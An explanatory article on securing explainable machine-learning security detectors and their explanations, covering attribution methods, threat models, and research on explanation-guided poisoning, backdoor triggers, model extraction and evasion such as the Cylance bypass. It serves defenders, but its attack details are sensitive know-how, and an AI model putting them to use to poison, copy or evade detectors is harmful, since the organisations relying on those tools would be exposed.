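# Protecting explainable security models and their explanations from tampering and unauthorised access

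## How AI-based security tools explain their decisions

Many security products use machine learning to decide whether a file, email, website or network connection is malicious. The program that makes this decision is called a security model. It learns from many past examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and it often outputs only a score. The people who act on the score usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives and investigates an organisation's alerts. A score alone gives them little information, so many tools add an explanation, which is information intended to show why the model made its decision, such as a ranked list of features. The method or program that computes the explanation is called the explainer.

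Explanations also give attackers new ways to attack a detector. Attackers can try to corrupt any detector's training data, alter its model or disguise a malicious file. If the detector explains its decisions, they can also falsify an explanation so that an analyst dismisses a true alert, or read explanations to learn how to copy or evade the detector. Protecting an explainable detector therefore means protecting its decisions, its explanations and everything that produces them.

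### One alert, from link to stored report

Suppose an employee receives an email containing a link, and the mail system sends the link to a phishing detector. The detector collects the address, the page behind it, the domain's registration record, and the site's certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. A second program converts this raw data into features, which are numbers the model can process. *PHISHREV+* (2026), which presents a phishing detector, uses a dataset of 11,430 addresses with 87 features each, including the number of dots in the address and the age of the domain. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025) uses 16 features and treats an address of 54 or more characters as suspiciously long.

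Four features are enough to work through by hand. Each is 1 if true and 0 if not, and the model adds them up with fixed weights:

f(x) = 2.0 × (young domain) + 1.0 × (no HTTPS) + 0.5 × (long URL) − 1.5 × (trusted certificate)

The link in the email leads to a young domain that doesn't use HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. The link's address is short, and the domain has no trusted certificate. The input is therefore (1, 1, 0, 0) and the score is 3.0. If the tool raises an alert at 2.0 or above, this link goes to the SOC.

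The explainer calculates how much each feature counted, and a display presents the result so that an analyst can understand it quickly. *PROVEX* (2025), a prototype that explains alerts about suspicious chains of events on a computer, outlines a possible display in which the analyst clicks an alert and sees a graph of the events, with a note that a web server started a command shell, something the system had never observed before. The last step is to store the explanation. According to Elastic's *Feature importance*, a documentation page for the company's data-analysis software, the program can store the explanation values in the results field of every record it scores, but only if the operator switches this on. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* (2025) recommends writing such values into incident tickets and the central security log, where auditors can find them later.

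An attacker has something to alter, and usually something to read, at each step.

| Stage | What an attacker could alter | What an attacker could read |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The address and the page, which the attacker writes anyway | Employees' mail and browsing records |
| Features | The extraction program, or the domain-age lookup it relies on | The list of features and their cut-offs |
| Score | The weights, the alert threshold, the training data | The weights and the scores |
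| Explanation | The explainer, its settings, its reference data | The contribution of each feature |
| Analyst's display | The order, number and wording of the reasons shown | Whatever is on the screen |
| Stored report | The ticket or log entry | Past explanations for the whole organisation |

Together, these parts make up the explanation pipeline, and a weakness in any one of them is enough to make an explanation unreliable. For example, even if the model and the explainer are sound, somebody can still alter the explanation by editing the ticket.

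Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, put the computation in a form that is useful for defenders too:

e(x) = φ(f, x; R)

Here f is the security model, x the input, φ the explainer and e(x) the explanation. R is whatever else the explainer uses, which may include reference data (a sample of ordinary records to compare against), training examples, the model's gradients (how steeply the score changes with each feature) or a program that proposes alternative inputs. Changing R can change the explanation without changing the model or its decision, yet R is easy to overlook when listing what to protect.

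### Models people can read, and explanations computed afterwards

A phishing score with four weights hardly needs a separate explanation method, because anyone can read the weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Linear models and short decision trees are therefore called interpretable by design. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees are too complex to read directly, so a separate method has to explain their decisions after training, which researchers call post-hoc explanation.

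Developers mostly accept post-hoc explanation for the sake of accuracy, and the gain can be small. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) trained two models on a public collection of botnet traffic. A gradient boosting machine, which combines many small trees, reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, while a single decision tree with nine nodes reached 83.6%. A glance at the tree also showed that it relied on the start time of each connection, which is useless for judging future traffic. Finding the same flaw in the larger model required a post-hoc explainer. This is one dataset, and the larger model was not state of the art, so the result doesn't settle how much accuracy is lost in general by using a readable model. Tree-based models also become harder to read as they grow, and following paths through a hundred trees at once doesn't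 help anyone understand a detector.

Choosing between an interpretable model and one with a separate explainer affects security as well as accuracy. An interpretable model has no explainer for an attacker to corrupt, but its full explanation is the model itself, so anyone who sees that explanation has the model.

### LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients produce feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to the decision. A counterfactual instead shows a similar input for which the model would have made a different decision.

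**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method needs only query access to the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, has the model score each one, and fits a small linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The small model's weights are the explanation. Because the phishing score is itself linear, a fit made directly to its four features would recover the weights 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5. For a more complicated model, the fit holds only near the input in question, and if the model is highly nonlinear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation. For LIME, R includes how the copies are made, how closeness is measured and how many features the explanation may contain.

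**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout among players. SHAP starts from the average score over the reference data, reveals the features of the input one at a time, and notes how far the expected score moves at each step. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over all orders. With M features, and v(S) for the expected score when the model knows only the features in the set S, feature i receives

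Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The values always add up to the gap between the actual score and the average one. The number of sets doubles with every feature, though, and 87 features give about 10^26 of them. Practical versions therefore estimate the values from a sample or, like TreeSHAP, exploit the structure of decision trees to get exact answers quickly. For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to the weight times the distance from the reference average:

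| Feature | Weight | Reference average | This link | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young domain | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 |
| No HTTPS | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.0 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7 |
| Long URL | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.2 |
| Trusted certificate | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.75 |

The reference score is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.75 = 0.15, and the four values sum to 2.85, the difference between 0.15 and 3.0. In the last row, the certificate contributes 0.75 even though the site has no trusted certificate, because half the reference sites have one and its absence counts against this site.

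The features are not all independent, because a site without HTTPS has no certificate to show. If the explainer takes this into account and treats the other features as unrelated, learning about HTTPS first moves the expected score by 1.45, learning about it after the certificate moves it by 0.4, and the average is 0.925. The certificate's share drops to 0.525. "No HTTPS" and "trusted certificate" therefore swap places in the ranking, even though the model, link and reference data are the same. The choice of reference data also matters. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* warns that attributions may change significantly when users switch baselines.

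**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed this method for neural networks, where software can calculate gradients. A gradient taken only at the input can mislead. If the score has already levelled off there, the gradient is zero, even for the feature that drove the score up. Integrated Gradients therefore starts from a neutral baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

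(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The results sum to the difference between the score F at the input and at the baseline. A black picture is a natural baseline for images, but it is less obvious what a neutral program file or network connection would look like, and the choice affects the explanation. The phishing link gets the same four numbers as in the table when the baseline is the reference averages, but it gets 2.0, 1.0, 0 and 0 when the baseline is all zeros, so the explanation no longer includes the missing certificate.

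**Counterfactual explanations** state how an input would have to differ for the model to reach a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives a typical example: a bank refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000, and would have approved it at £45,000. A program searches for an input x′ that stays near the original x but brings the model close to the desired output y′. It does this by minimising λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where d measures distance, and raising λ until the output is close enough. For the phishing link, an older domain would lower the score to 1.0 and cancel the alert. Adding only a trusted certificate would also cancel it, at 1.5, but a site with a certificate and no HTTPS makes no sense. The search in the paper also produced impossible inputs, assigning fractional and negative values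 to a variable that could only be 0 or 1. The paper points out that researchers who try to fool image classifiers run essentially the same search. In security, an explanation that helps an analyst understand an alert can also show a phisher what to change to avoid one.

Explanation methods often disagree even when nobody has interfered, so disagreement between two explainers is weak evidence of tampering. In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) compared nine explainers on system logs, malware and manipulated images, and found large differences in which features the explainers ranked as relevant.

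### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers commonly sort harms into those affecting confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2004, defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure" and integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes availability in terms of "timely and reliable access". Each term applies to both the decision and its explanation.

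Keeping a decision confidential means protecting the model's weights, threshold, training data and scores, while keeping an explanation confidential means protecting the attributions or counterfactuals, the reference records behind them and every stored copy. An organisation can protect the decision but not the explanation, for instance if it restricts access to the model but sends the explanation (1.6, 0.7, −0.2, 0.75) to anyone who asks why the tool blocked a link. Oksuz and colleagues treat stored explanations as sensitive data because several attacks start from an explanation that the system produced for someone else.

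The decision has integrity if the approved model returns 3.0 when given the link's true features. The explanation has integrity if the approved explainer produced it from the same model and input, with the approved R, and it reaches the analyst unchanged. If someone swapped the values for "young domain" and "long URL" on their way to the screen, the score would still be 3.0 and the values would still sum to 2.85. But the analyst would read that a long address caused the alert, see that the address is short, and close the ticket as a false alarm. An explanation that has not been tampered with can still be a poor account of a complicated model.

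Availability depends largely on whether the decision arrives in time to block the link and the explanation arrives in time for the analyst to use it. Explanations can be slow to produce. On a laptop in 2016, LIME took under three seconds to explain one decision by a random forest of 1,000 trees, and around ten minutes for one by a large image network. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), on defences for small connected devices, also lists added delay as a drawback of explanation. An attacker could flood a tool with suspicious inputs so that the explainer falls far behind while the detector keeps running.

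### Where such explanations were in use in 2025 and 2026

Explanations appear in most kinds of detection. In phishing detection, *Explainable Machine Learning for Phishing Detection on Heterogeneous Datasets with MCP-Enabled Deployment* (2026) uses LIME to draw a bar for each feature, such as the state of the site's certificate, that raises or lowers a link's score. For malware, Alshudukhi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation Lightweight Explainable AI for Cybersecurity*, describe a SHAP analysis in which the number of sections in a program file and the size of its code mattered most, much as human analysts would expect. In network intrusion detection, *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a review of work from 2020 to 2024 that found TreeSHAP dominant in industrial systems built on collections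 of models. For investigators, *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes SHAP charts in forensic reports, but warns that they show statistical association and cannot prove malicious intent.

It is harder to tell how much SOCs rely on these methods day to day. Much of the literature describes prototypes, and Nadeem and colleagues found that only 14% of the studies they reviewed had tested explanations on users, with a median of eight participants. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals among the available methods, along with language models that rewrite attributions in plainer words. It also identifies barriers to adoption: poor integration with analysts' existing tools, explanations that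 don't match the concepts analysts work with, and slowness during live investigations.

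## Deciding what to protect and from whom

No company can protect every part of an explanation pipeline against everyone, so the work begins with a threat model, a written statement of which attackers the company expects and what their goals, knowledge and capabilities are. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) uses these three headings to describe an attacker. Every later choice depends on the threat model. For example, encrypting stored explanations does not protect against a vendor who falsified them before storage.

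A useful threat model also states its limits. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents a tool for catching malicious models that people download from public platforms. In its threat model, the attacker wants to run hidden code on the victim's computer when the victim loads or uses the model. The attacker can test models against scanners before publishing them, but has no earlier access to the victim's machine. The paper excludes attackers who already control the operating system, so readers know not to rely on the tool against them.

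### The assets

The list of assets to protect needs seven entries: the training data, the model, the explainer, the reference data, the live inputs, the explanations and the stored reports. It helps to note who holds each one. A company that buys a detector usually holds only its own files and reports, while the vendor holds most of the rest.

Reference data should be listed separately among the assets to protect. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, tested an attack that makes a chosen feature look less important by changing only the reference data.

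Logs are easy to miss when deciding what to protect, but they can serve as explanations even if nobody designed them to. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* describes how two researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber looked for a way past a commercial malware detector in 2019. According to their own account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, they switched on the product's verbose logging and obtained detailed scoring information. They then disguised malware by appending selected strings to it. The vendor, Cylance, told CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, that it had strengthened the model and removed the features most open to tampering.

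### Four points of manipulation

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) sorts attacks by whether the attacker changes the input, the dataset, the model or the whole system.

**Input.** The attacker writes the file or message, or intercepts it on the way to the detector. Malware authors always control the input, but they have to keep their program working, so adding content is easier than removing it. For example, an Android app can contain a web address that its code never uses.

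**Dataset.** The attacker plants records in the training data and waits for the developer to train on them. For example, a criminal might upload doctored files to a public malware collection. Researchers have studied this thoroughly as a way to corrupt decisions, but much less as a way to corrupt explanations.

**Model.** The attacker changes the model's weights or substitutes another model. Whether the new model passes the owner's tests depends on which tests the owner runs. Suppose a detector misses 5 of 100 malicious test files, and an altered version catches those 5 but misses 5 others. Both score 95%, so an accuracy test can't distinguish them. Comparing their results file by file shows that they disagree on 10 files, but a customer installing a detector for the first time has no earlier version to compare it with.

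**System.** The attacker controls the software that produces and delivers decisions and explanations. A dishonest operator could use one model to make decisions and a more presentable one to compute the explanations. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes a narrower case, in which software between a language model and the user's screen rewrites the explanation but leaves the model's output unchanged. Changing the reference data also fits best in this category.

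Noppel counts system manipulation among the most powerful abilities an attacker can have, but an attacker with this ability doesn't necessarily have all the others. For example, someone who controls a company's console can't alter the training data on the vendor's premises. A threat model should therefore list each ability separately instead of assuming that protection against the "strongest" attacker also covers every other attacker.

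### Altering, preserving or ignoring

At any of these points, an attacker may want to change the decision, keep it unchanged or ignore it, and has the same three options for the explanation. Five of these combinations matter in practice.

| Decision | Explanation | Noppel's name | Security example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter | Ignore | Prediction-only | A phisher waits until a domain is no longer young, so the link from the earlier example scores 1.0 and raises no alert |
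| Ignore | Alter | Explanation-only | An attacker sends many files that produce nonsensical reasons, whatever the verdict, until analysts stop reading reasons |
| Preserve | Alter | Prediction-preserving | The detector flags the malware, but the explanation points to a harmless feature and the analyst dismisses the alert |
| Alter | Preserve | Explanation-preserving | A file with a hidden trigger passes as harmless, and the trigger doesn't appear among the reasons |
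| Alter | Alter | Dual | A malicious app passes as harmless, and the explanation lists features common in ordinary apps |

Every attack except the prediction-only attack is explanation-aware, meaning the attacker deliberately changes or preserves the explanation. Noppel carried out the dual attack by training an Android malware detector to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

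Names for these attacks vary between authors, which makes vendors' claims hard to compare. Mia and Pritom call a prediction-preserving attack an "I-attack" and a dual attack a "CI-attack". For backdoors, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) uses "red-herring" for the dual kind and "full disguise" for the explanation-preserving kind. It is safer to record the attacker's goals for the prediction and the explanation than the attack's name.

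Attacks that alter the explanation also differ in what they change it to. A targeted attack replaces every explanation with the same false one, such as one that puts "long URL" at the top of every phishing alert. An untargeted attack can produce any explanation that is far enough from the true one. Noppel adds a semitargeted attack, in which the false explanation depends on the true one. For the phishing link with the values (1.6, 0.7, −0.2, 0.75), the attacker might set the 1.6 for "young domain" to zero and leave the other values unchanged. This is harder to spot by eye because most of the explanation is genuine.

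An attacker who wants to preserve explanations has to decide what a normal explanation looks like. Noppel argues for copying what an untampered model would produce, including its faults. An explanation that perfectly matched an expert's view of the file could arouse suspicion.

### Protection against one attacker can help another

It would be convenient to ask for "robust explanations" and leave it there. Noppel shows why this doesn't work. Take two nearly identical files, the second of which contains one extra string. A defender could impose any of these requirements:

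| Requirement for nearly identical files | Attack it counters | Attack it fails to stop, or helps |
|---|---|---|
| If the decisions match, the explanations must be similar | Prediction-preserving | Dual: the decision changes, so the requirement no longer applies |
| The explanations must always be similar | Prediction-preserving and dual | Explanation-preserving: the defence itself keeps the explanation unchanged |
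| If the decisions differ, the explanations must differ clearly | Explanation-preserving | Untargeted dual: the attacker wanted a very different explanation anyway |

Suppose an attacker adds a string to a malicious file and the detector then classifies it as benign. If similar files must always get similar explanations, the disguised file gets nearly the same explanation as the original, which helps the attacker hide the string that changed the verdict. If the explanation must instead change whenever the decision does, an attacker who only wants to confuse the analyst has more room to do so. No explainer can satisfy both requirements for this pair of files.

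This is a logical argument, not a measurement, and Noppel leaves open how far the requirements conflict for realistic combinations of attackers. But it means that a vendor who advertises robust explanations should say which attacker goal they are robust against. Even the research term "attributional robustness" refers to different requirements in different papers.

The right choice depends on how people use the explanations. If analysts read them only for files that the detector has flagged, a prediction-preserving attack is the main danger, and it is sensible to require that matching decisions have similar explanations. If analysts also spot-check files that the detector has cleared, they need protection from explanation-preserving and dual attacks as well, and no single requirement in the table provides that protection.

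### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Many attackers only want to read explanations, either to copy the model or to learn about private data. Oksuz and colleagues identify five ways in which they get hold of them:

- **The service returns it.** The attacker submits a file and reads the reasons. The Cylance log is close to this case, since the product produced the information on request.
- **The attacker derives it.** The attacker collects the detector's decisions, trains an imitation on them and explains the imitation. Switching off the explanation feature doesn't prevent this.
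- **It leaks from another user.** Someone forwards, intercepts or steals an explanation that the system produced for another person, perhaps in an incident ticket.
- **The attacker has privileged access.** A developer can see quantities that the service never shows to customers, such as how strongly each training record influenced the model.
- **The owner releases a global model.** A vendor might publish a small decision tree that approximates the whole detector. Nobody needs an account to study it, and the vendor can't take it back.

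Limiting the number of queries protects against attacks that rely on many queries but not against a stolen ticket, so the threat model has to record which routes of attack exist.

### Why "black-box" is not enough

Security papers often classify attackers by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. The black-box category is imprecise because "outputs" can mean many different things.

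How much a "black-box" attacker can learn about a model depends on what the service returns. Suppose an attacker knows that the four-feature phishing model is a weighted sum but doesn't know the weights. If the service returns only "alert" or "no alert", the attacker can't determine the weights even by testing all 16 possible inputs, because a weight of 1.1 instead of 1.0 for "no HTTPS" would produce the same answers. If the service returns scores, five links are enough, one with none of the four features and one for each feature alone. If the service returns the gradient as an explanation, a single query gives all four weights (2.0, 1.0, 0.5, −1.5).

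Oksuz and colleagues therefore replace the colour with six entries:

T = ⟨G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q⟩

G is the attacker's goal and the asset at stake. K_M is what the attacker knows about the model, and K_D is any other data or knowledge the attacker has. O is what the service returns as its prediction, and A_E is how the attacker obtains explanations. Q is how many queries the attacker can make and whether they can adapt each one to earlier answers. In the gradient example, the attacker wants to copy the model (G), knows that it is a weighted sum (K_M), gets the explanation from the service (A_E) and can make one query (Q).

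The threat model also needs separate entries for the parties. The caller sends the request, the data subject is the person whose record the explanation concerns, and the attacker may be neither. In a SOC, a mail gateway might request an explanation of an employee's message, and a contractor with access to the tickets might read it. In some privacy attacks, the attacker first acts as a caller, querying the service with invented records to learn how explanations relate to inputs, and then uses that knowledge to reconstruct a stranger's record from a leaked explanation. A threat model that assumes callers learn only about themselves would miss such attacks.

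### Roles and permissions

Mia and Pritom connect attacks on explanations to three roles. A developer with full access can adjust the model until it produces misleading explanations. An auditor with partial or black-box access can wrap the model in another program or change the explainer's settings. An ordinary user can only submit crafted inputs.

Their tests on phishing, malware, intrusion and fraudulent-shop data suggest that an attack's success depends heavily on the attacker's access. The attacks that needed an auditor's access mostly succeeded in making a chosen feature look less important, while the two open to anybody mostly failed. Those failures offer limited reassurance, because Mia and Pritom had to rebuild one of the failed attacks without its original code. The roles also overlap, since their summary assigns one attack to the auditor even though it requires changing the model,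 which their definitions reserve for the developer. The threat model can start from job titles, but it should also list what each person can actually read and change.

Permissions lead naturally to controls. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, links the three kinds of harm from the previous section to three functions of network security. Authentication establishes that data is legitimate, authorisation determines which data may influence the model and who may see its answers, and accounting records who used it. The setting is electricity networks, but the mapping carries over:

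| Attack | Harm | Functions involved |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising an input | Integrity | Authentication |
| Poisoning the training data, including backdoors | Integrity | Authentication, authorisation |
| Sending inputs that use up computing power | Availability | Authentication |
| Poisoning that makes the model useless | Availability | Authentication, authorisation |
| Copying the model, or extracting private records | Confidentiality | Authorisation, accounting |

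In this account, white-box attacks often come from insiders and black-box attacks from outsiders. The mapping is weakest, at least for malware detection, where it pairs disguised inputs with authentication. A malware detector is meant to examine files from untrusted senders, and verifying who sent a file doesn't make it safe. Sánchez Collado counts checks on the data itself as part of authentication, and a malware detector would have to rely on those.

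### A threat table for a purchased malware detector

Suppose a company licenses a malware detector. A program on each laptop sends features of new files to the vendor's cloud service, which returns a score and a SHAP list. Analysts read the lists in a web console, and the company keeps them in its ticket system for a year. A first threat table might look like this:

| Attacker | Access at the start | Point of manipulation | Source of explanations | Goal |
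|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal with a copy of the product | A private test lab | Input | Returned by the service | Alter the decision, using the explanation as a guide |
| Dishonest vendor | Training data, model, explainer, updates | Dataset, model or system | Privileged access | Hide a weakness, or let chosen files through with believable reasons |
| Intruder at an honest vendor | A stolen developer account | Model or system | Privileged access | Let the intruder's own malware through at every customer |
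| Malicious analyst | Console and tickets, no administrator rights | System: the stored ticket | Leaked from other users | Get a true alert dismissed, or sell what the tickets reveal |
| Dishonest auditor | Explainer settings and reference data | System | Returned by the service | Preserve decisions but make the detector's reasoning look sound |
| Thief of stored reports | A copy of the ticket database | None | Leaked from other users | Learn about employees' files and what the detector notices |

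The best-documented attacker is the criminal with a copy of the detector. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that criminals rent access to security products, steal logins for them or pose as real companies to buy them. The security company Sophos found an attacker developing malware in a private lab by repeatedly testing it against security software. A company protecting a detector should therefore assume that a capable criminal has already seen the detector's explanations for its decisions.

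The dishonest vendor is harder to deal with because the buyer depends on the vendor for almost all the evidence. The vendor may want only to win a contract, not to spy. If its model relied on a useless clue, like the connection start times in the earlier botnet example, it could show the buyer explanations from a better-looking model. In Noppel's threat model for backdoors, the attacker controls the whole training process and sells a model that performs as well as a clean one, so the buyer would find nothing wrong by testing its accuracy.

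An intruder may also compromise an honest vendor. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that the Russian security firm Kaspersky was compromised in 2015 and 2023, but adds that ordinary criminals generally prefer testing their attacks against security products to attacking the companies that make them. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists altered models and poisoned training data among the things intruders leave behind to keep their access. The buyer sees the same symptoms whether the vendor or an intruder altered the model, but an honest vendor can help investigate.

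A malicious analyst needs no knowledge of machine learning. Swapping two reasons in a ticket, much as in the earlier phishing example, may be enough to close a case. Here the caller is the program on the laptop, the data subject is the employee whose file it examined, and the attacker is a colleague with a valid login. SecurityWeek reports that criminals sometimes offer insiders more than $20,000 to help them access security tools, so an analyst may also give criminals that access.

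The company should list its exclusions under the table. This table excludes anyone with administrator rights on the console, who could rewrite every explanation shown there, and leaves that risk to ordinary server security. The entries depend on how the vendor has built the product. If an update moves the explainer from the cloud to the laptops, the criminal in the first row, who could previously only read explanations, can study and alter the explainer itself.

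## Keeping the training data clean

A poisoner supplies some of the examples a detector learns from, whereas most attackers in the threat table start with a finished detector.

### Why outsiders can write to security datasets

A commercial malware detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Vendors can't write that much software themselves, so they collect files from customers, public threat feeds and scanning services. The best-known scanning service, VirusTotal, scans each submitted file with dozens of commercial antivirus engines and stores it with their verdicts, which dataset builders use as labels. EMBER, a public dataset describing 1.1 million Windows programs, labels a file as malicious if at least 40 engines flagged it. Anyone can submit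 files to VirusTotal, including attackers. Intrusion detectors learn from recorded network traffic, so anyone who can send packets during the recording can add to the training data.

Someone has already tried to poison training data through VirusTotal. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reproduces the case from MITRE's *ATLAS* and credits McAfee's research team, while PromptRiskDB's *Threat intelligence atlas* dates it to 2020. The team noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had arrived within a short time, with the same compile time and code that was between 74% and 98% similar. Someone had used metame, a program that rewrites code, to turn one original into many mutants. Most of the mutants wouldn't run, but several vendors began classifying them as the ransomware. The change that put the case into the catalogue's files,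 *added VirusTotal case-study*, states that the mutants poisoned the data from which models learn to recognise the family. The case is good evidence that outsiders can get files that don't run labelled as malware. It is weak evidence that any product got worse, because the change doesn't include a detector's results from before and after the poisoning.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Under Siege*, did the same thing on purpose and measured the effect. They hid a tiny file that antivirus engines recognise, such as a 55-byte image, in the resources folder of harmless Android apps. The apps behaved as before, and the three feature extractors under test ignore that folder. VirusTotal's engines flagged all 160 apps the team uploaded, with an average of 13 of 62 engines flagging each one. When the team repackaged 20,284 apps without the extra file, no engine flagged any of them.

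The team simulated the next step, training detectors on mislabelled apps, to avoid polluting public data further. With false alarms limited to 1%, five altered copies of TikTok (0.015% of the training set) made two of three detectors flag the real TikTok as malware in every run. With a 0.1% limit, five copies had no effect on those two detectors. Weakening a detector overall took more mislabelled apps. When they made up 1% of the training set, a neural network's detection rate at the 0.1% limit fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, while a tree-based model's fell only from 85.2% to 83.9%.

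### How explanations help an attacker place a trigger

Poisoning can work even when the labels are correct. Severi and colleagues studied an attacker who can't influence the labels. The attacker takes harmless programs, sets a few of their features to chosen values and submits them. The engines correctly label them harmless, and the model learns to associate this combination of values, called the trigger, with harmless programs. The attacker then gives malware the same values so that it passes.

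The difficulty is choosing the features, since EMBER has 2,351 of them. Feature attributions solve it. Suppose an attacker has SHAP values for three files, where positive numbers push towards "malware" and negative ones towards "harmless":

| Feature | File A | File B | File C | Sum | Sum ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sections | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −2.4 | 2.4 |
| Linker version | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
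| File size | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The number of sections is a strong sign that software is harmless. The linker version also matters, but it doesn't consistently indicate either harmless or malicious software, so a modest number of planted files could determine which one it indicates. File size isn't worth changing.

Severi and colleagues used such sums to build a trigger in two ways. Independent selection picks the features with the largest sums, ignoring signs, then gives each a value that is rare or that only weakly affects the model's verdict. Few genuine files counteract the planted ones, but the combination of values looks odd. Combined selection picks the feature and common value that look most harmless, discards every file without that value, and repeats the search on the rest. Because each step keeps only combinations that occur in real software, hundreds or thousands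 of genuine Windows programs may share the trigger.

The team tried this on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. The last column counts only malware that the unpoisoned model had caught.

| Target | What the attacker could change | Training data poisoned | Triggered malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, tree-based model | Any 8 features, as numbers only | 1% | Under 3% |
| Windows, tree-based model | 17 features editable in real programs, with SHAP values obtained by queries | 1% | 44.6% |
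| PDF, random forest | 30 features | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Android, linear model | 30 features | 2% | 42.9% |

In the first experiment, accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. The attack weakens as the assumptions become more realistic. When the attacker was limited to editable features, a fifth of the training data, a substitute model and combined selection, poisoning 1% of the data reduced detection of triggered malware by about 11%, and poisoning 4% (24,000 files for EMBER) reduced it by about 40%. Editing also broke some of the malware, so only 61% to 66% of the successfully altered samples still behaved maliciously in a sandbox.

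Other researchers have followed, though many altered numerical data instead of program files. Lan and colleagues list 15 earlier poisoning studies on malware detectors, and only seven altered real programs.

### Poisoning intrusion detectors on the electricity grid

Sánchez Collado tested explanation-guided poisoning on detectors that watch network traffic in electrical substations. One detector classifies streams of current and voltage measurements as normal traffic, faults or one of two kinds of attack. Sánchez Collado ranked its features with SHAP, LIME and two other importance measures, added random noise to at most eight highly ranked features, retrained the model and repeated this five times.

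| Features given noise | Accuracy | Attack records taken for normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.53% | 81 |
| Eight at random | 99.41% | 97 |
| Eight that SHAP ranked highest | 99.03% | 194 |
| Five that all four measures ranked highly | 99.09% | 180 |

Using SHAP to guide the poisoning doubled the number of missed attacks and lowered the detector's accuracy by only half a percentage point. But the method isn't reliable. When the attacker chose from the combined lists of two measures, the detector missed about 80 attacks, no more than without poisoning. A second detector, for control messages, never mistook an attack for normal traffic under any version of the method, and its accuracy stayed above 98%.

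The dissertation's most striking number is a 962% rise in targeted errors, from 26 to 276 on average, with a standard deviation of 372. It comes from a model that classifies electrical power disturbances, not an intrusion detector. Noise in 160 random features caused far more targeted errors.

A third detector looks for replayed commands to Siemens industrial controllers. The attacker sits between a controller and its control station and knows how the detector builds its features. The attacker labels traffic by watching how operators react, then uses it to train a copy of the detector. When applied to the copy, SHAP, LIME and a related method pointed to a byte pattern from a harmless "read" command. The attacker then replays that command while the operator is collecting training data. Raising the pattern's count by 1% cut the detector's accuracy from 98.86% to 92.39%, and raising it by 5%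 cut accuracy to 68.44%. Always predicting an attack would give about 62% accuracy on this data. The 1% and 5% are the sizes of the changes to the feature, and these changes affected about two thirds of the records.

The attacks also targeted timestamps, because these ranked highly in the explanations for the measurement detector. Simulated tampering with satellite time signals altered 68,303 of 84,000 records and lowered accuracy from 99.52% to as low as 93.30%. These attacks have to alter a much larger share of the data than the malware attacks do. That is plausible for someone who controls a network link during recording, but much less so for someone uploading files.

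### Corrupting explanations through data alone

All of these attacks corrupt the model's decisions, but they may also leave a clue in its explanations. If a model has learned to rely on a trigger, its explanations may rank the trigger's features highly whenever they appear. To remove this clue, an attacker has to corrupt the explanations too, and doing that through training data has so far taken a lot of resources and produced fragile results.

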